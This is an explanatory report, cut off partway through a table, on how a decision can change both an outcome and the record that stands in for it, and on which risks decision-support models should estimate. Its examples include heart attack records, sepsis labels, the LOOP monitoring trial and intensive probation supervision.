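# When a decision changes both an outcome and its recorded proxy: measuring risk for decision-support models

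## Outcomes, records and decisions

A decision-support model is a statistical model that estimates how likely some outcome is for a particular person, to help someone decide what to do. A doctor may look at the estimate before enrolling a patient in a care programme, a judge before setting release conditions, or a school before offering a pupil extra help. Many of these models are risk assessment instruments, which reduce the details of a case to a score for how likely a bad outcome is. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) report that there are over 4.1 million child abuse and neglect calls a year in the United States. For each call, a worker must decide whether to open an investigation. Agencies in California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania were then at various stages of introducing risk scores to advise these workers, who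 would still make the decision.

Developers build such a model from past cases. For each case they have a set of characteristics (age, earlier diagnoses, previous calls to the agency) and a record of the action taken and what happened afterwards. A learning algorithm finds the pattern that best links the characteristics to the recorded result, and the model then applies that pattern to new people. But the recorded result is often not quite what doctors, judges or social workers care about.

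The target outcome, Y*, is the event of interest, and the proxy, Y, is the recorded stand-in for it. Y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, while Y is 1 if the record shows the event and 0 if not. In *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), Guerdan, Wu and colleagues list familiar pairs: cost of care stands in for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and a supervisor's review for job performance.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen what to predict. Textbook measurement begins with a concept, designs a test for it and then collects data. The interviewees mostly began with data their organisation already held, tried a candidate variable, and replaced it if, for example, it proved too hard to predict. Whether the variable captured the concept was one of five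 concerns, alongside simplicity, predictability, the ease of moving the model elsewhere, and cost. The sample is small and covers only two fields, but the accounts show how a careful team can end up with an imperfect proxy.

### How a record goes wrong

A proxy can record an event that did not happen or miss one that did. The false positive rate, α = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0), is the share of people without the event whose record shows one. The false negative rate, β = P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1), is the share of real events missing from the record. Here Y is the proxy, Y* is the actual outcome, P means probability and the bar means "given that".

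Heart attacks are a good test of how large these rates get, because one might expect hospitals to record them well. *Validity of Acute Cardiovascular Outcome Diagnoses Recorded in European Electronic Health Records* (Davidson, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) reviews 81 studies that checked coded diagnoses of heart attack, heart failure or stroke against a better source. Eleven of the studies reported the share of real heart attacks that appeared in the record. This ranged from 56% to 97%, so β was between 3% and 44%, though all but one of the studies found a share of 80% or more. Only three studies reported the share of people without a heart attack whose record correctly showed none. This was 93% to 100%, so α was at most 7%. Davidson and colleagues judged the records accurate enough overall for research.

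These figures probably make the record look more accurate than it is, though. Most of the studies checked the coded diagnosis against the patient's fuller medical notes, and a heart attack that the patient never saw a doctor about appears in neither. According to *Electrocardiographic criteria for silent myocardial infarction*, silent or unrecognised heart attacks make up between a third and nearly a half of all those that researchers find when they follow a group of people over time. If none of these reach the medical record, β is at least a third even without coding mistakes.

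*Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, the current international consensus statement by Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026), explains that no single criterion can confirm a heart attack. Clinicians combine symptoms, a blood marker of heart muscle damage, the electrocardiogram and sometimes imaging, and this can lead to false diagnoses. Among patients who have acute damage but lack ST-segment elevation, the best-known electrocardiogram sign, later imaging points to another diagnosis in about 1 case in 20, so a patient who never gets the scan may keep the wrong diagnosis.

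So the record depends partly on the patient's heart and partly on how much medical attention the patient gets, which many of these decisions allocate.

### One patient, two options, four values

The decision is T, where T = 1 means intervening and T = 0 means not intervening. If the decision can affect what happens, each person has two possible outcomes, one under each option, which statisticians call potential outcomes. The target outcome would be Y₀* without the intervention and Y₁* with it. The proxy also has two potential values, Y₀ and Y₁, because the record might also depend on the decision.

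*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a patient whom a clinic considers for a high-risk care management programme, which gives closer care to people likely to need it. The clinic turns the patient away, and the patient then has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. If the clinic had enrolled the patient, the programme would have averted the heart attack, but a doctor would have diagnosed one by mistake.

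| Option | Heart attack (target outcome) | Diagnosis (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled, T = 0 (the option the clinic took) | Y₀* = 1: heart attack | **Y₀ = 0: no diagnosis. The only value in the record** |
| Enrolled, T = 1 (did not occur) | Y₁* = 0: no heart attack | Y₁ = 1: mistaken diagnosis |

The situation in the bottom row never occurred. In the top row, the patient had a heart attack, but it was not recorded. A developer receives only the patient's characteristics, the fact that the clinic did not enrol the patient, and a recorded outcome of 0.

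The rule that connects the table to the data is called consistency. In symbols, Y = T × Y₁ + (1 − T) × Y₀, and the same holds for Y* with its two potential values. Setting T to 0 leaves Y₀, and setting it to 1 leaves Y₁. The rule assumes that a person's result depends on their own treatment and not on anybody else's. Coston and colleagues think this is reasonable for child protection, where investigating one family is unlikely to change what happens to another.

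The 0, taken at face value, means that the patient stayed well without help. A model trained on many such records would learn to give low scores to similar patients, who are the people the programme could protect. Finding out about the missed heart attack would correct the top row, but it wouldn't show whether enrolment could have prevented the heart attack.

It wouldn't help either to see this patient's recorded diagnosis under both options, even if that were possible. The diagnosis goes from 0 without the programme to 1 with it, so the programme seems to cause a heart attack. The true outcome goes from 1 to 0, so the programme actually prevents one. The recorded effect has the wrong sign because the record misses a real heart attack without the programme and includes a false one with it.

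The patient is hypothetical, and both mistakes are unlikely to happen to the same person, but each is plausible by itself. Someone outside the programme sees doctors less often, so a heart attack with mild symptoms can pass unnoticed. Someone inside it gets more tests, and so has more chances of a misleading result. The review of European records offers some evidence for the second mechanism. Four studies checked the same diagnostic code for heart attack, and in three of them at least 85% of the recorded heart attacks were real. In the fourth, which looked only at patients who already had a drug-releasing stent in a coronary artery, 42% were real. This evidence is weak because patients with stents differ from other patients in many ways, and because the share of recorded events that are real also depends on how common real events are in the group, even when α and β stay the same.

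### Error rates for each option

A single patient has no error rate, only errors. Across many patients, each option has its own pair of rates:

α₀ = P(Y₀ = 1 | Y₀* = 0) and β₀ = P(Y₀ = 0 | Y₀* = 1) without the intervention,

α₁ = P(Y₁ = 1 | Y₁* = 0) and β₁ = P(Y₁ = 0 | Y₁* = 1) with it.

When α₀ differs from α₁, or β₀ from β₁, the proxy has option-dependent measurement error. In their 2023 paper, Guerdan and colleagues call this treatment-conditional outcome measurement error.

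A decision can change the target outcome, as when a drug prevents heart attacks. If one laboratory reads every patient's tests in the same way, whether or not they got the drug, the error rates are equal under both options. A decision can also change the record without changing the target. In *Conditional differential measurement error* (2022), Huang and Makar give the example of a diet programme whose participants report what they eat. Participants may misreport their diet to look compliant, so the reported diet can improve while the real one stays the same.

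A decision often changes both an outcome and the record used as its proxy. An investigation by a child protection agency can change the danger a child is in, and it also changes the chance that the child enters foster care, one of the records agencies use as a proxy for harm. Guerdan and colleagues give this example in *Ground(less) Truth* and contrast it with tasks such as estimating the nutritional content of a meal, where no decision about the estimate changes the food.

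The usual way to describe a proxy's accuracy is with one α and one β for everybody. If the rates differ by option, the single α is an average of the two:

α = α₀ × P(T = 0 | Y* = 0) + α₁ × P(T = 1 | Y* = 0).

The weights are the shares of people without the event who received each option. The formula assumes that the error rates under an option would be the same for those who received it and those who did not. The single β is likewise an average of β₀ and β₁, weighted by the shares of people with the event who received each option.

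The central difficulty is that a single pair of error rates for the whole population averages the rates under the two options, weighted by the share of people who received each, and so may match neither. When past decision-makers rarely intervened, the overall rates are close to those for people left alone, but can be far off for people who got the intervention. Guerdan and colleagues found this pattern when they re-analysed data from a well-known audit of health costs as a proxy for medical need. If a new model leads a clinic to enrol more patients, the weights shift, so the overall α and β change even though diagnosis under each option has not, and an accuracy check from before the model's arrival no longer applies.

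Differences in a proxy's error between options matter most for the decision the model is meant to support. A decision-maker who compares risk with and without an intervention needs both estimates to be right, or at least wrong by the same amount. A proxy that misses many events without the intervention and few with it makes inaction look safer than it is.

### Two literatures that met late

Researchers had studied each half of this problem for years before anyone put the halves together for prediction.

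In machine learning, the recorded answer that a model trains on is called a label, and a label with errors is called noisy. Early theory, from 1988, assumed that every label flips at random with the same probability. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues allowed two probabilities, one for true positives that turn negative (β in this report) and one for true negatives that turn positive (α). The two had to add up to less than 1, which means that the record must still show the event more often for people who had it than for people who did not. Under that condition, they proved that a learner who knows both rates can adjust the training procedure to correct for the flips. On one artificial dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. Their set-up contains a person's characteristics, a true label and a flipped label, but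 no decision, so the error rates can depend only on the true label.

Noisy labels matter more now that language models do much of the labelling. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), ignoring label errors can bias a later statistical analysis even when more than 90% of the labels are correct. Its remedy uses at least three imperfect labels for each item. The paper is about annotating data for analysis, and its basic set-up does not cover how an intervention affects the label.

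The other literature accounts for the effects of decisions but treats the recorded outcome as the real one. Coston and colleagues pointed out that developers usually train risk scores on what happened under past decisions, whereas a decision-maker needs the risk under the decision being considered. If investigations protected certain families in the past, those families look safe in the data, and a model will underestimate the risk they would face without an investigation. The paper defines the risk under a given decision using potential outcomes. But the outcome it predicts in its child protection data is a new call to the hotline within six months, so a family that comes to harm without anyone calling is counted as having a good outcome.

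Guerdan and colleagues (2022) were the first to join the two lines under the present name, in *Counterfactual Decision Support Under Treatment-Conditional Outcome Measurement Error*, a paper from a workshop on causal machine learning. They observed that methods for predicting risk under several possible actions all treated the observed label as correct, though labels such as diagnoses and re-arrests are proxies. They proposed a correction and tried it on synthetic data. The 2023 paper developed the same idea at length, with the heart attack example and experiments on data from real trials.

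Statisticians knew that treatment can distort a record before either paper appeared. They call it differential measurement error when mistakes in the measured outcome vary with the treatment, and in 2013 Iván Díaz and Mark van der Laan published a way to test how much such errors could matter. Huang and Makar, who presented their diet study at the same 2022 workshop, built on that tradition, aiming to put upper and lower limits on a treatment's effect when one group misreports. Guerdan and colleagues added the question of how to predict a given person's risk under each option when treatment distorts the record.

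Few researchers who study how people use model predictions had been asking such questions. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on model-assisted decision-making, most of them published between 2018 and 2022. In 66 of these experiments, the design assumed both that the proxy was the same as the target outcome and that the decision did not affect it.

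## Deciding which risk the model should report

Even if the record were perfect, so that Y and Y* always agreed, a developer would still have to choose which risk to estimate, because "the patient's risk of a heart attack" has more than one meaning when the decision can change the outcome.

### Four quantities for one person

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary 65-year-old patient, Jane, with type 2 diabetes and raised blood pressure. One of the paper's models, built on UK health records, estimates her risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years at 17.25% if she takes no blood pressure medication and 12.79% if she takes it throughout. The difference, 4.46 percentage points, is the estimated benefit of the medication for her.

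An ordinary prediction model would instead report the risk among women like Jane in the past data, some of whom took the medication. If a quarter of them took it and were otherwise no different from the rest, that risk would be about 0.75 × 17.25% + 0.25 × 12.79% = 16.1%. If three quarters had taken it, the risk would be 13.9%. The reported risk depends on how often doctors used to prescribe the medication, even though Jane's risk with it and her risk without it are the same in both cases.

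With X for a person's recorded characteristics and x for their particular values, the four quantities are:

- the risk under past practice, P(Y* = 1 | X = x)
- the risk without the intervention, P(Y₀* = 1 | X = x)
- the risk with the intervention, P(Y₁* = 1 | X = x)
- the effect of the intervention, P(Y₁* = 1 | X = x) − P(Y₀* = 1 | X = x)

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn that a model that predicts risk under past practice can become inaccurate when an agency expands or ends a programme, or when one jurisdiction borrows a model from another with different programmes. For example, a score trained before a court introduced services that reduce re-arrest will overestimate the risk of defendants who now get those services.

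### Offering help and granting opportunities

The right choice depends on what the decision-maker is giving out. Guerdan and colleagues describe two kinds of policy in *Ground(less) Truth*. Under "selective intervention", an organisation helps people who would probably do badly without help, such as pupils who would fail without tutoring, so it needs to know each person's risk without the intervention. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child welfare score used in Pennsylvania, likewise set out to estimate the risk of maltreatment before the county steps in.

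Under "selective opportunity", an organisation grants something people want, such as a loan or release on bail, and tries to avoid a bad result. A lender needs the probability that the applicant will default if given the loan. If T = 1 means granting the loan, this is the risk under T = 1.

One score may have to serve both purposes. Judges in the United States use risk scores to decide whom to release before trial, and some courts also use them to recommend supervised release, which can mean electronic monitoring or support services. A judge choosing between detention and unconditional release needs to know the risk if the defendant is released without conditions. To decide who should get supervision, the judge would also want to know how much supervision lowers that risk.

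The decision to treat can depend on a patient's risk without treatment as well as on the treatment's effect. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova give an example in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020). An invasive procedure might improve two patients' chances by the same amount, but if one of them will probably recover anyway, a doctor may reasonably operate only on the other. Sometimes a single risk is enough to decide. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025) that a patient whose risk is low without treatment may not need it, however well it works, and that a very poor outlook even with treatment can be a reason not to start.

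The risk without help can also mislead an agency that uses it to decide who would gain most from help. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. The prediction may be right, but extra support would do little. Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that required unemployed people to attend employment and training services if a model predicted a long spell on benefits. A 2003 study found that the predicted length of the spell was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

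Liu and colleagues also studied supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, which for a time recommended supervision based on predicted risk. Supervision seemed to reduce missed court dates slightly more among riskier defendants, but its estimated effect was also larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others. The riskiest defendants were therefore not necessarily those whom supervision would help most. These estimates are exploratory, and an agency may have moral reasons to put the worst-off first even if others would benefit more. A model that reports the risk under each option lets the agency prioritize by either risk or effect, since the effect is the difference between the two risks.

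### Why common models give the wrong risk

Past data usually include people who had the treatment in question. Van Geloven and colleagues examine how developers of medical models handle this. Some developers include treatment as a predictor, some keep only treated or only untreated people, and some ignore treatment.

The PREDICT equations estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and one of their inputs is whether the person takes blood pressure medication. They come from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a ratio of total to HDL cholesterol of 3.5, the equations give a risk of 15% if the user enters "yes" for medication and 11% for "no". The estimate is higher with medication because doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises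 the risk of cardiovascular disease, and the equations do not include that history. The difference is therefore not a reason for her to stop taking her tablets. Sperrin and colleagues found the same pattern in UK data, where an ordinary model gave Jane a risk of 17.68% with medication and 15.32% without.

Adding predictors can make a model's risk estimates a worse guide to decisions. Researchers fitted a model of COVID-19 deaths to the records of more than 17 million UK adults, and it showed a lower risk for smokers than for non-smokers. But the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, and this probably hid part of smoking's harm. The researchers had warned against interpreting the estimates as causal effects, but policymakers in France still nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

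One example of restricted data comes from models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of life support in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. A systematic review found 58 studies of models that predict how ECMO patients fare, and all 58 used only patients who had received it. Yet the stated primary aim of 11 of these studies was to inform decisions about starting ECMO in new patients. Doctors had already chosen the patients in the data, perhaps for reasons that the models leave out, so the predictions may not hold for someone whose doctor is still deciding. The models also cannot predict what would happen to that person without ECMO.

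Keeping only untreated people has the same weakness. If the developers of PREDICT had used only people who were off medication, their equations would still have put the 75-year-old woman's risk at around 11%, because those people tend to be healthier in ways the equations don't include. According to the general rule in Coston and colleagues' 2020 paper, a model trained only on people who received no protective help underestimates the risk without help if past decision-makers gave that help to people whose risk was higher for reasons missing from the model's inputs.

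If developers ignore treatment altogether, they get the risk under past practice, which van Geloven and colleagues call the risk "under current care". For example, a well-known model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia to find low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care, which worked. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their low scores would have taken away the care that kept the scores low.

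QRISK3, a model that UK doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a subtler version of this problem. For that decision, a doctor would want the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease without statins. But the developers did not account for people in the data who started taking statins during the ten years. A patient may have a low score partly because similar people went on to take the drug.

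Using such a model can also make it outdated by changing the treatment decisions its predictions depend on. The risk under current care can still be useful, and in a preprint of their article, van Geloven and colleagues (2024) suggest using it for psychological support for patients and for planning care.

### Three conditions for learning from past decisions

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems because they assign treatment at random. But trials are often small and have strict entry criteria, so most developers use ordinary records. They can estimate the risk under an option from these records if three conditions hold.

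One is consistency, which means that each person's recorded outcome is the one that would occur under the option they received. It can fail when one name covers different interventions. In Cook County, supervised release means electronic monitoring, whereas a pilot programme in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. If a developer pooled records from both places, the "risk under supervised release" would be the risk under a mixture of the two programmes, which no defendant could receive.

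There must also be no hidden confounding. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who received an option and those who did not must have had the same risk under that option. This condition fails if a defendant's demeanour, which is not in the data, influences judges and is also related to reoffending. Released and detained defendants with identical files would then differ in risk.

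Sometimes the missing information is recorded but cannot be processed in time for the model to use it. Staff on a child abuse hotline hear what the caller says, and the agency keeps a recording, but Coston and colleagues noted in 2020 that existing case management software could not analyse the call in time to produce a score. They proposed training in two stages. The developer first estimates the outcome for past cases that received the option of interest, using everything known about them, including the call. A second model then learns to predict those estimates from the information that staff will have on screen. Its prediction averages the estimated risk over what callers say in similar cases, which avoids the bias that comes from leaving the calls out of training.

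Finally, everyone must have had some chance of receiving each option, so the propensity must lie above 0 and below 1 for every combination of characteristics. If a hospital had admitted every pneumonia patient with asthma, its records could not show how such patients fare when treated at home, no matter how many records it had.

Together, the conditions connect the risk under option t (0 or 1) to the data:

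P(Yₜ = 1 | X = x) = P(Yₜ = 1 | T = t, X = x) = P(Y = 1 | T = t, X = x).

The first equality follows from the absence of hidden confounding and the second from consistency. The condition on propensities ensures that there are people with T = t and X = x to learn from.

A developer estimates the expression on the right by using only data from people who received option t. This method is therefore sound under these conditions, but it fails when the recorded characteristics do not capture why those people received that option.

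The formula also contains Y, not Y*. If the record can be wrong, the three conditions give only the probability that the record will show an event under each option. To get the risk of the event itself, a developer also needs to know how the record errs under each option.

### When ordinary prediction is enough

None of this is necessary when the decision cannot change the outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that many policy decisions are like this. It compares a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The person with the umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, but the policymaker needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

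In their argument, a decision-maker wants to maximise a payoff π that depends on both the decision and the outcome. Using T for the decision and Y for the outcome, a change in the decision alters the payoff by

dπ/dT = ∂π/∂T + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂T).

The first term is the direct value of the decision for a given outcome, such as the value of an umbrella when it rains. Calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the value of changing the outcome, and it contains a causal effect, ∂Y/∂T. Umbrellas do not affect the rain, so in this example the effect is zero. The risk is then the same with the decision, without it and under past practice, so an ordinary model estimates all three.

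Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards. In a sample from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after the operation. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that giving those operations to eligible patients at lower risk would avoid about 10,500 futile procedures a year. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. Their argument works as long as surgery has little effect on survival after the first month.

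Bail, which Kleinberg and colleagues also list as a prediction problem, is a less convincing example. Wang and colleagues reply in *Against Predictive Optimization* that decisions based on a prediction can alter the predicted outcome. Higher bail can make reoffending more likely, and a more expensive loan is harder to repay. A model trained on past cases mixes the results of different bail amounts and loan terms, so it may not accurately predict what would happen under the terms now on offer.

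Liu and colleagues identify an intermediate case, in which the intervention changes the outcome but works so well for everyone that the choice of whom to help depends only on who needs it. They suggest that this may be true of a programme in Los Angeles that uses predictions to offer cash to people at risk of homelessness. If the money nearly always works, the agency only has to find the people who would lose their homes without it. But the agency must already know that the money works, and it still has to estimate each person's risk of homelessness without the money.

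Wang and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the effects of decisions takes extra assumptions or data, and that a lender who ran an experiment might wait years to see who repays. These difficulties are a good reason to use ordinary prediction where the decision has little or no effect on the outcome, but not for a programme whose purpose is to change the outcome.

### Decisions that come up more than once

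So far T has been a single choice, but doctors often postpone a decision or return to it later, which makes "without the intervention" ambiguous. *Risk-based decision making* (Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman with a high-risk pregnancy who is in labour and may need a caesarean. A model could predict the risk of serious harm to her or the baby under any of these plans: a vaginal delivery no matter what happens, no caesarean for the next hour and usual care after that, or a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal.

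The version with usual care is closest to how doctors decide, since nobody commits in advance to a vaginal delivery whatever happens. But the estimate then depends on past practice again, so the model will only suit hospitals that make the later decisions similarly. If staff consult the model every hour, learning from past data also becomes harder, because at each hour the records must contain whatever influenced the choice, and women with similar histories must have had some chance of each option.

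Updating the inputs can introduce another error, which Sperrin and colleagues demonstrate with an example patient, Jane. Their model takes the effect of blood pressure medication from published trials and holds it fixed. At her first visit, Jane's systolic blood pressure is 140, and her risk is 12.79% with medication and 17.25% without. She starts the medication and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The model now gives 11.05% with medication and 14.96% without. But her risk on medication should still be about 12.79%, because the drug has only worked as expected. The model has counted the drug's benefit twice, once through the fixed effect and again through the lower blood pressure.

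Their solution is to keep using Jane's blood pressure from before treatment. At both visits, a model fitted this way gives her a risk of 13.01% with medication and 17.54% without it. But the pre-treatment reading was missing for 37% of the women who were already taking the medication when the data began. The method also assumes that Jane's blood pressure would have stayed the same without the drug, which becomes less plausible over the years.

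Diet and exercise affect several risk factors at once, so Sperrin and colleagues also built a model in two parts. The first part is an ordinary prediction model that estimates risk at the first visit. The second uses published estimates of causal effects to adjust that risk as the risk factors change. Jane's risk starts at 16.88% and falls to 12.80% if she loses weight and lowers her cholesterol.

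It is hard to tell how accurate these numbers are. For the main test, Sperrin and colleagues constructed the outcomes people would have had under a given treatment, using the same drug effects they had built into the models, so the models' good results could not show whether those effects were right. A second test used only people who had kept to one course of treatment and weighted them to represent everybody. The two-part model did worse on this test, but the test also had problems. A few people had very large weights, which suggests that some courses of treatment were rare among people like them. The same method also got the direction of known treatment effects wrong, a sign of hidden confounding.

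Repeated decisions affect both the patient and the record. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of methods for predicting how a disease will progress under different treatments, describes medical care as a feedback system. Risk estimates influence treatment, treatment changes the disease, and both affect what clinicians measure and when.

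## Finding out whether the decision changes the record

The right correction for errors in the record depends on whether those errors are equally common under both options. A developer cannot tell this from the records alone, because the number of recorded events rises whether more events happen or staff notice more of them. The developer has to find out how staff produce the records, and should look for studies that measured the outcome separately.

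### Two paths from the decision to the record

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. The diagram for a decision-support model includes a person's characteristics X, the decision T, the target outcome Y* and its proxy Y. Arrows run from X to T and to Y* because a person's characteristics influence both the choice of option and what happens afterwards. An arrow runs from Y* to Y because real events tend to be recorded. If the decision can change the outcome, there is also an arrow from T to Y*.

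The remaining possible arrow runs directly from T to Y. To decide whether to draw it, the developer can imagine two people with the same characteristics and the same true outcome, only one of whom received the intervention. If one would be more likely than the other to have an event on record, the arrow belongs in the diagram. Guerdan and colleagues' *Ground(less) Truth* includes this arrow in its diagram and gives the example of a medical programme that improves patients' health while raising the cost of their care.

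The diagram then has two paths from the decision to the record:

- decision → target outcome → record
- decision → record

A decision can change the record by changing the target outcome, which is the benefit or harm that a decision-maker wants to predict. It can also change the record directly, which affects only how well the record matches what happened.

A short calculation shows why this matters for the error rates. Let pₜ be the share of people who would have the event under option t. The share with a recorded event is then

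(1 − βₜ) × pₜ + αₜ × (1 − pₜ).

The first term counts real events that reach the record, and the second counts false entries. The path through the target changes pₜ, while the direct path changes αₜ and βₜ. If the error rates are the same under both options, the difference between the two recorded shares is

(1 − α − β) × (p₁ − p₀).

As long as α and β add up to less than 1, the factor in front lies between 0 and 1, so the recorded effect has the same sign as the true effect and cannot be larger. This gives a test for any randomised trial that measured both the outcome and its record. If the record differs between the groups by more percentage points than the outcome does, or in the opposite direction, and chance cannot explain this, the error rates must differ between the options.

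Error rates can also differ because the decision changes how severe the outcomes are. Suppose a drug prevents mainly severe heart attacks. The ones that still happen are mostly mild, and doctors miss mild heart attacks more often, so β is higher with the drug even though doctors examine everyone in the same way. A yes-or-no outcome hides this difference in severity, so a developer who suspects it can add severity to the diagram as a separate variable. Without such a difference, only the direct path makes the error rates differ.

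### Three ways a decision can reach the record directly

The most familiar way a decision changes the record is through closer observation, as when patients in a care programme get more tests than those outside it. The extra tests detect events that would otherwise be missed but also produce false alarms, so closer observation can both lower β and raise α.

An intervention can also generate entries itself. If a probation programme imposes a curfew, someone who stays out until two in the morning can be recorded as violating it. Someone on ordinary probation who does the same breaks no rule, so there is no violation to record. Watching the second person more closely would not remove this difference.

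Finally, the definition of the label can include an action by staff. For example, placement in foster care happens only if an agency acts. Sepsis is a less obvious example.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. No single test confirms it, so researchers who need labels for thousands of hospital stays usually work them out from electronic records. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 criteria of 2016, they look for a suspected infection together with a rise of at least two points in a score of organ dysfunction. An infection counts as suspected if clinicians ordered antibiotics and took a culture, a sample in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria, even if nothing grew. The antibiotics must follow the culture within 72 hours, or the culture must follow the antibiotics within 24 hours.

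A patient with an infection and failing organs does not meet this definition if nobody orders the culture and antibiotics, while a patient whose organs are failing for another reason can meet it if a cautious doctor orders both.

Suppose a model advises doctors on whether to start antibiotics, and T = 0 means giving none during the period that counts toward the label. Nobody can receive the label under T = 0, so α₀ is 0 and β₀ is 1. Because these add up to 1, the record contains no information about which untreated patients had sepsis. No statistical correction can recover that information, so the developer needs a different label. The problem is milder if T is only an alert, because doctors also order cultures and antibiotics without one. But some labels will then exist because of the alert, so they are a poor check on whether it was right.

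### Heart monitors and atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. It often causes no symptoms, so the number of people diagnosed depends heavily on how hard doctors look for it. The LOOP trial tested whether looking much harder would prevent strokes (Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2021, *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*).

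The researchers recruited 6,004 people in Denmark aged 70 to 90 who had no known atrial fibrillation but at least one other risk factor for stroke. They randomly assigned 1,501 to receive an implanted heart monitor and 4,503 to usual care. A doctor reviewed the monitors' transmissions every day, and the team recommended anticoagulants, which reduce clotting, to anyone with an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting six minutes or more. Over a median of more than five years, 31.8% of the monitored group were diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, against 12.2% of the usual-care group. In the monitored group, 4.5% had a stroke or, in a few cases, a clot that blocked another artery, against 5.6% of the usual-care group.

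A monitor does not cause atrial fibrillation, so the difference in diagnoses came through the direct path. The extra diagnoses were also real, in that at least two cardiologists independently checked the new episodes the monitors picked up. If the target outcome is atrial fibrillation lasting six minutes or more, monitoring lowered β.

The trial allows a rough estimate of what share of cases usual care missed. Because the groups were alike at the start, about 31.8% of the control group should have had the condition too, but only 12.2% had a diagnosis. Usual care therefore missed at least 1 − 12.2/31.8, or about 62%, of cases. The true figure is probably higher, since the monitors ran for a median of only 39 months and must have missed some cases. The estimate also depends on when the records are read. Three years after assignment, 28.4% of the monitored group and 6.0% of the control group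 had a diagnosis, so β under usual care was at least 79% by then.

But a developer might care only about atrial fibrillation that is dangerous enough to treat, and then many of the extra diagnoses could count as false. According to *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* (2026), most episodes in LOOP were brief. Svendsen and colleagues cite a registry study in which stroke risk rose significantly only when episodes lasted longer than 23.5 hours. A later analysis of the trial, *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, found that strokes from clots formed in the heart, the kind atrial fibrillation causes, were relatively rare.

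The same records can require opposite corrections to the model, depending on the target. If the target is any episode of six minutes, the true share is about 32% in both groups, and the developer must raise the estimate for people without a monitor. If the target is only the cases that usual care would have found, the true share is about 12% in both groups, and the developer must lower the estimate for people with a monitor.

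The reduction in strokes was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that the extra diagnoses were harmless. The researchers had planned it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 35% reduction. A null result is evidence of no effect only if its confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. Here the stroke rate was 20% lower in the monitored group, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% lower to 5% higher. That range includes a benefit that most doctors would want for their patients.

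People given usual care in the trial may also have been diagnosed more often than they would have been outside it. The researchers had expected about 3% of this control group to receive a diagnosis, and they suggest that taking part may have prompted some people to see their doctor. If so, records from outside the trial would miss even more cases.

A shorter period of observation distorts the record less. *Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation* (Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial in which researchers posted a 14-day heart-monitoring patch to 2,520 people aged 65 or older. Of these, 84% wore the patch and sent it back. The researchers compared all 2,520 with an equal number who received usual care. After two and a half years, 6.8% of the patch group and 5.4% of the control group had atrial fibrillation in their primary care records.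 The patches had found 89 cases, but the patch group had only 36 more recorded cases than the control group. Doctors may have found most of the others anyway, or some of the patch results may never have reached the records. Strokes occurred in 2.7% of the patch group and 2.5% of the control group, but with only 133 strokes in total, the trial could not rule out a reduction of about a quarter or an increase of about a half.

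### Intensive supervision and broken rules

All three direct routes appear in experiments that the research organisation RAND evaluated for the US Department of Justice between 1986 and 1991. *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) reports on 14 programmes in nine states, with about 2,000 offenders. Most of the programmes randomly assigned people to intensive supervision, with frequent meetings and unannounced drug tests, or to a less demanding alternative such as routine probation.

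A technical violation is a breach of the conditions of release, such as missing a treatment session or failing a drug test. Agencies sometimes treat it as a sign of criminal behaviour. The table compares the intensive group with the control group at six sites over one year.

| Site | Meetings with an officer per month | Any technical violation | Any arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, Texas | 4.0 v 1.9 | 81% v 33% | 44% v 40% |
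| Contra Costa, California | 2.7 v 0.5 | 64% v 41% | 29% v 27% |
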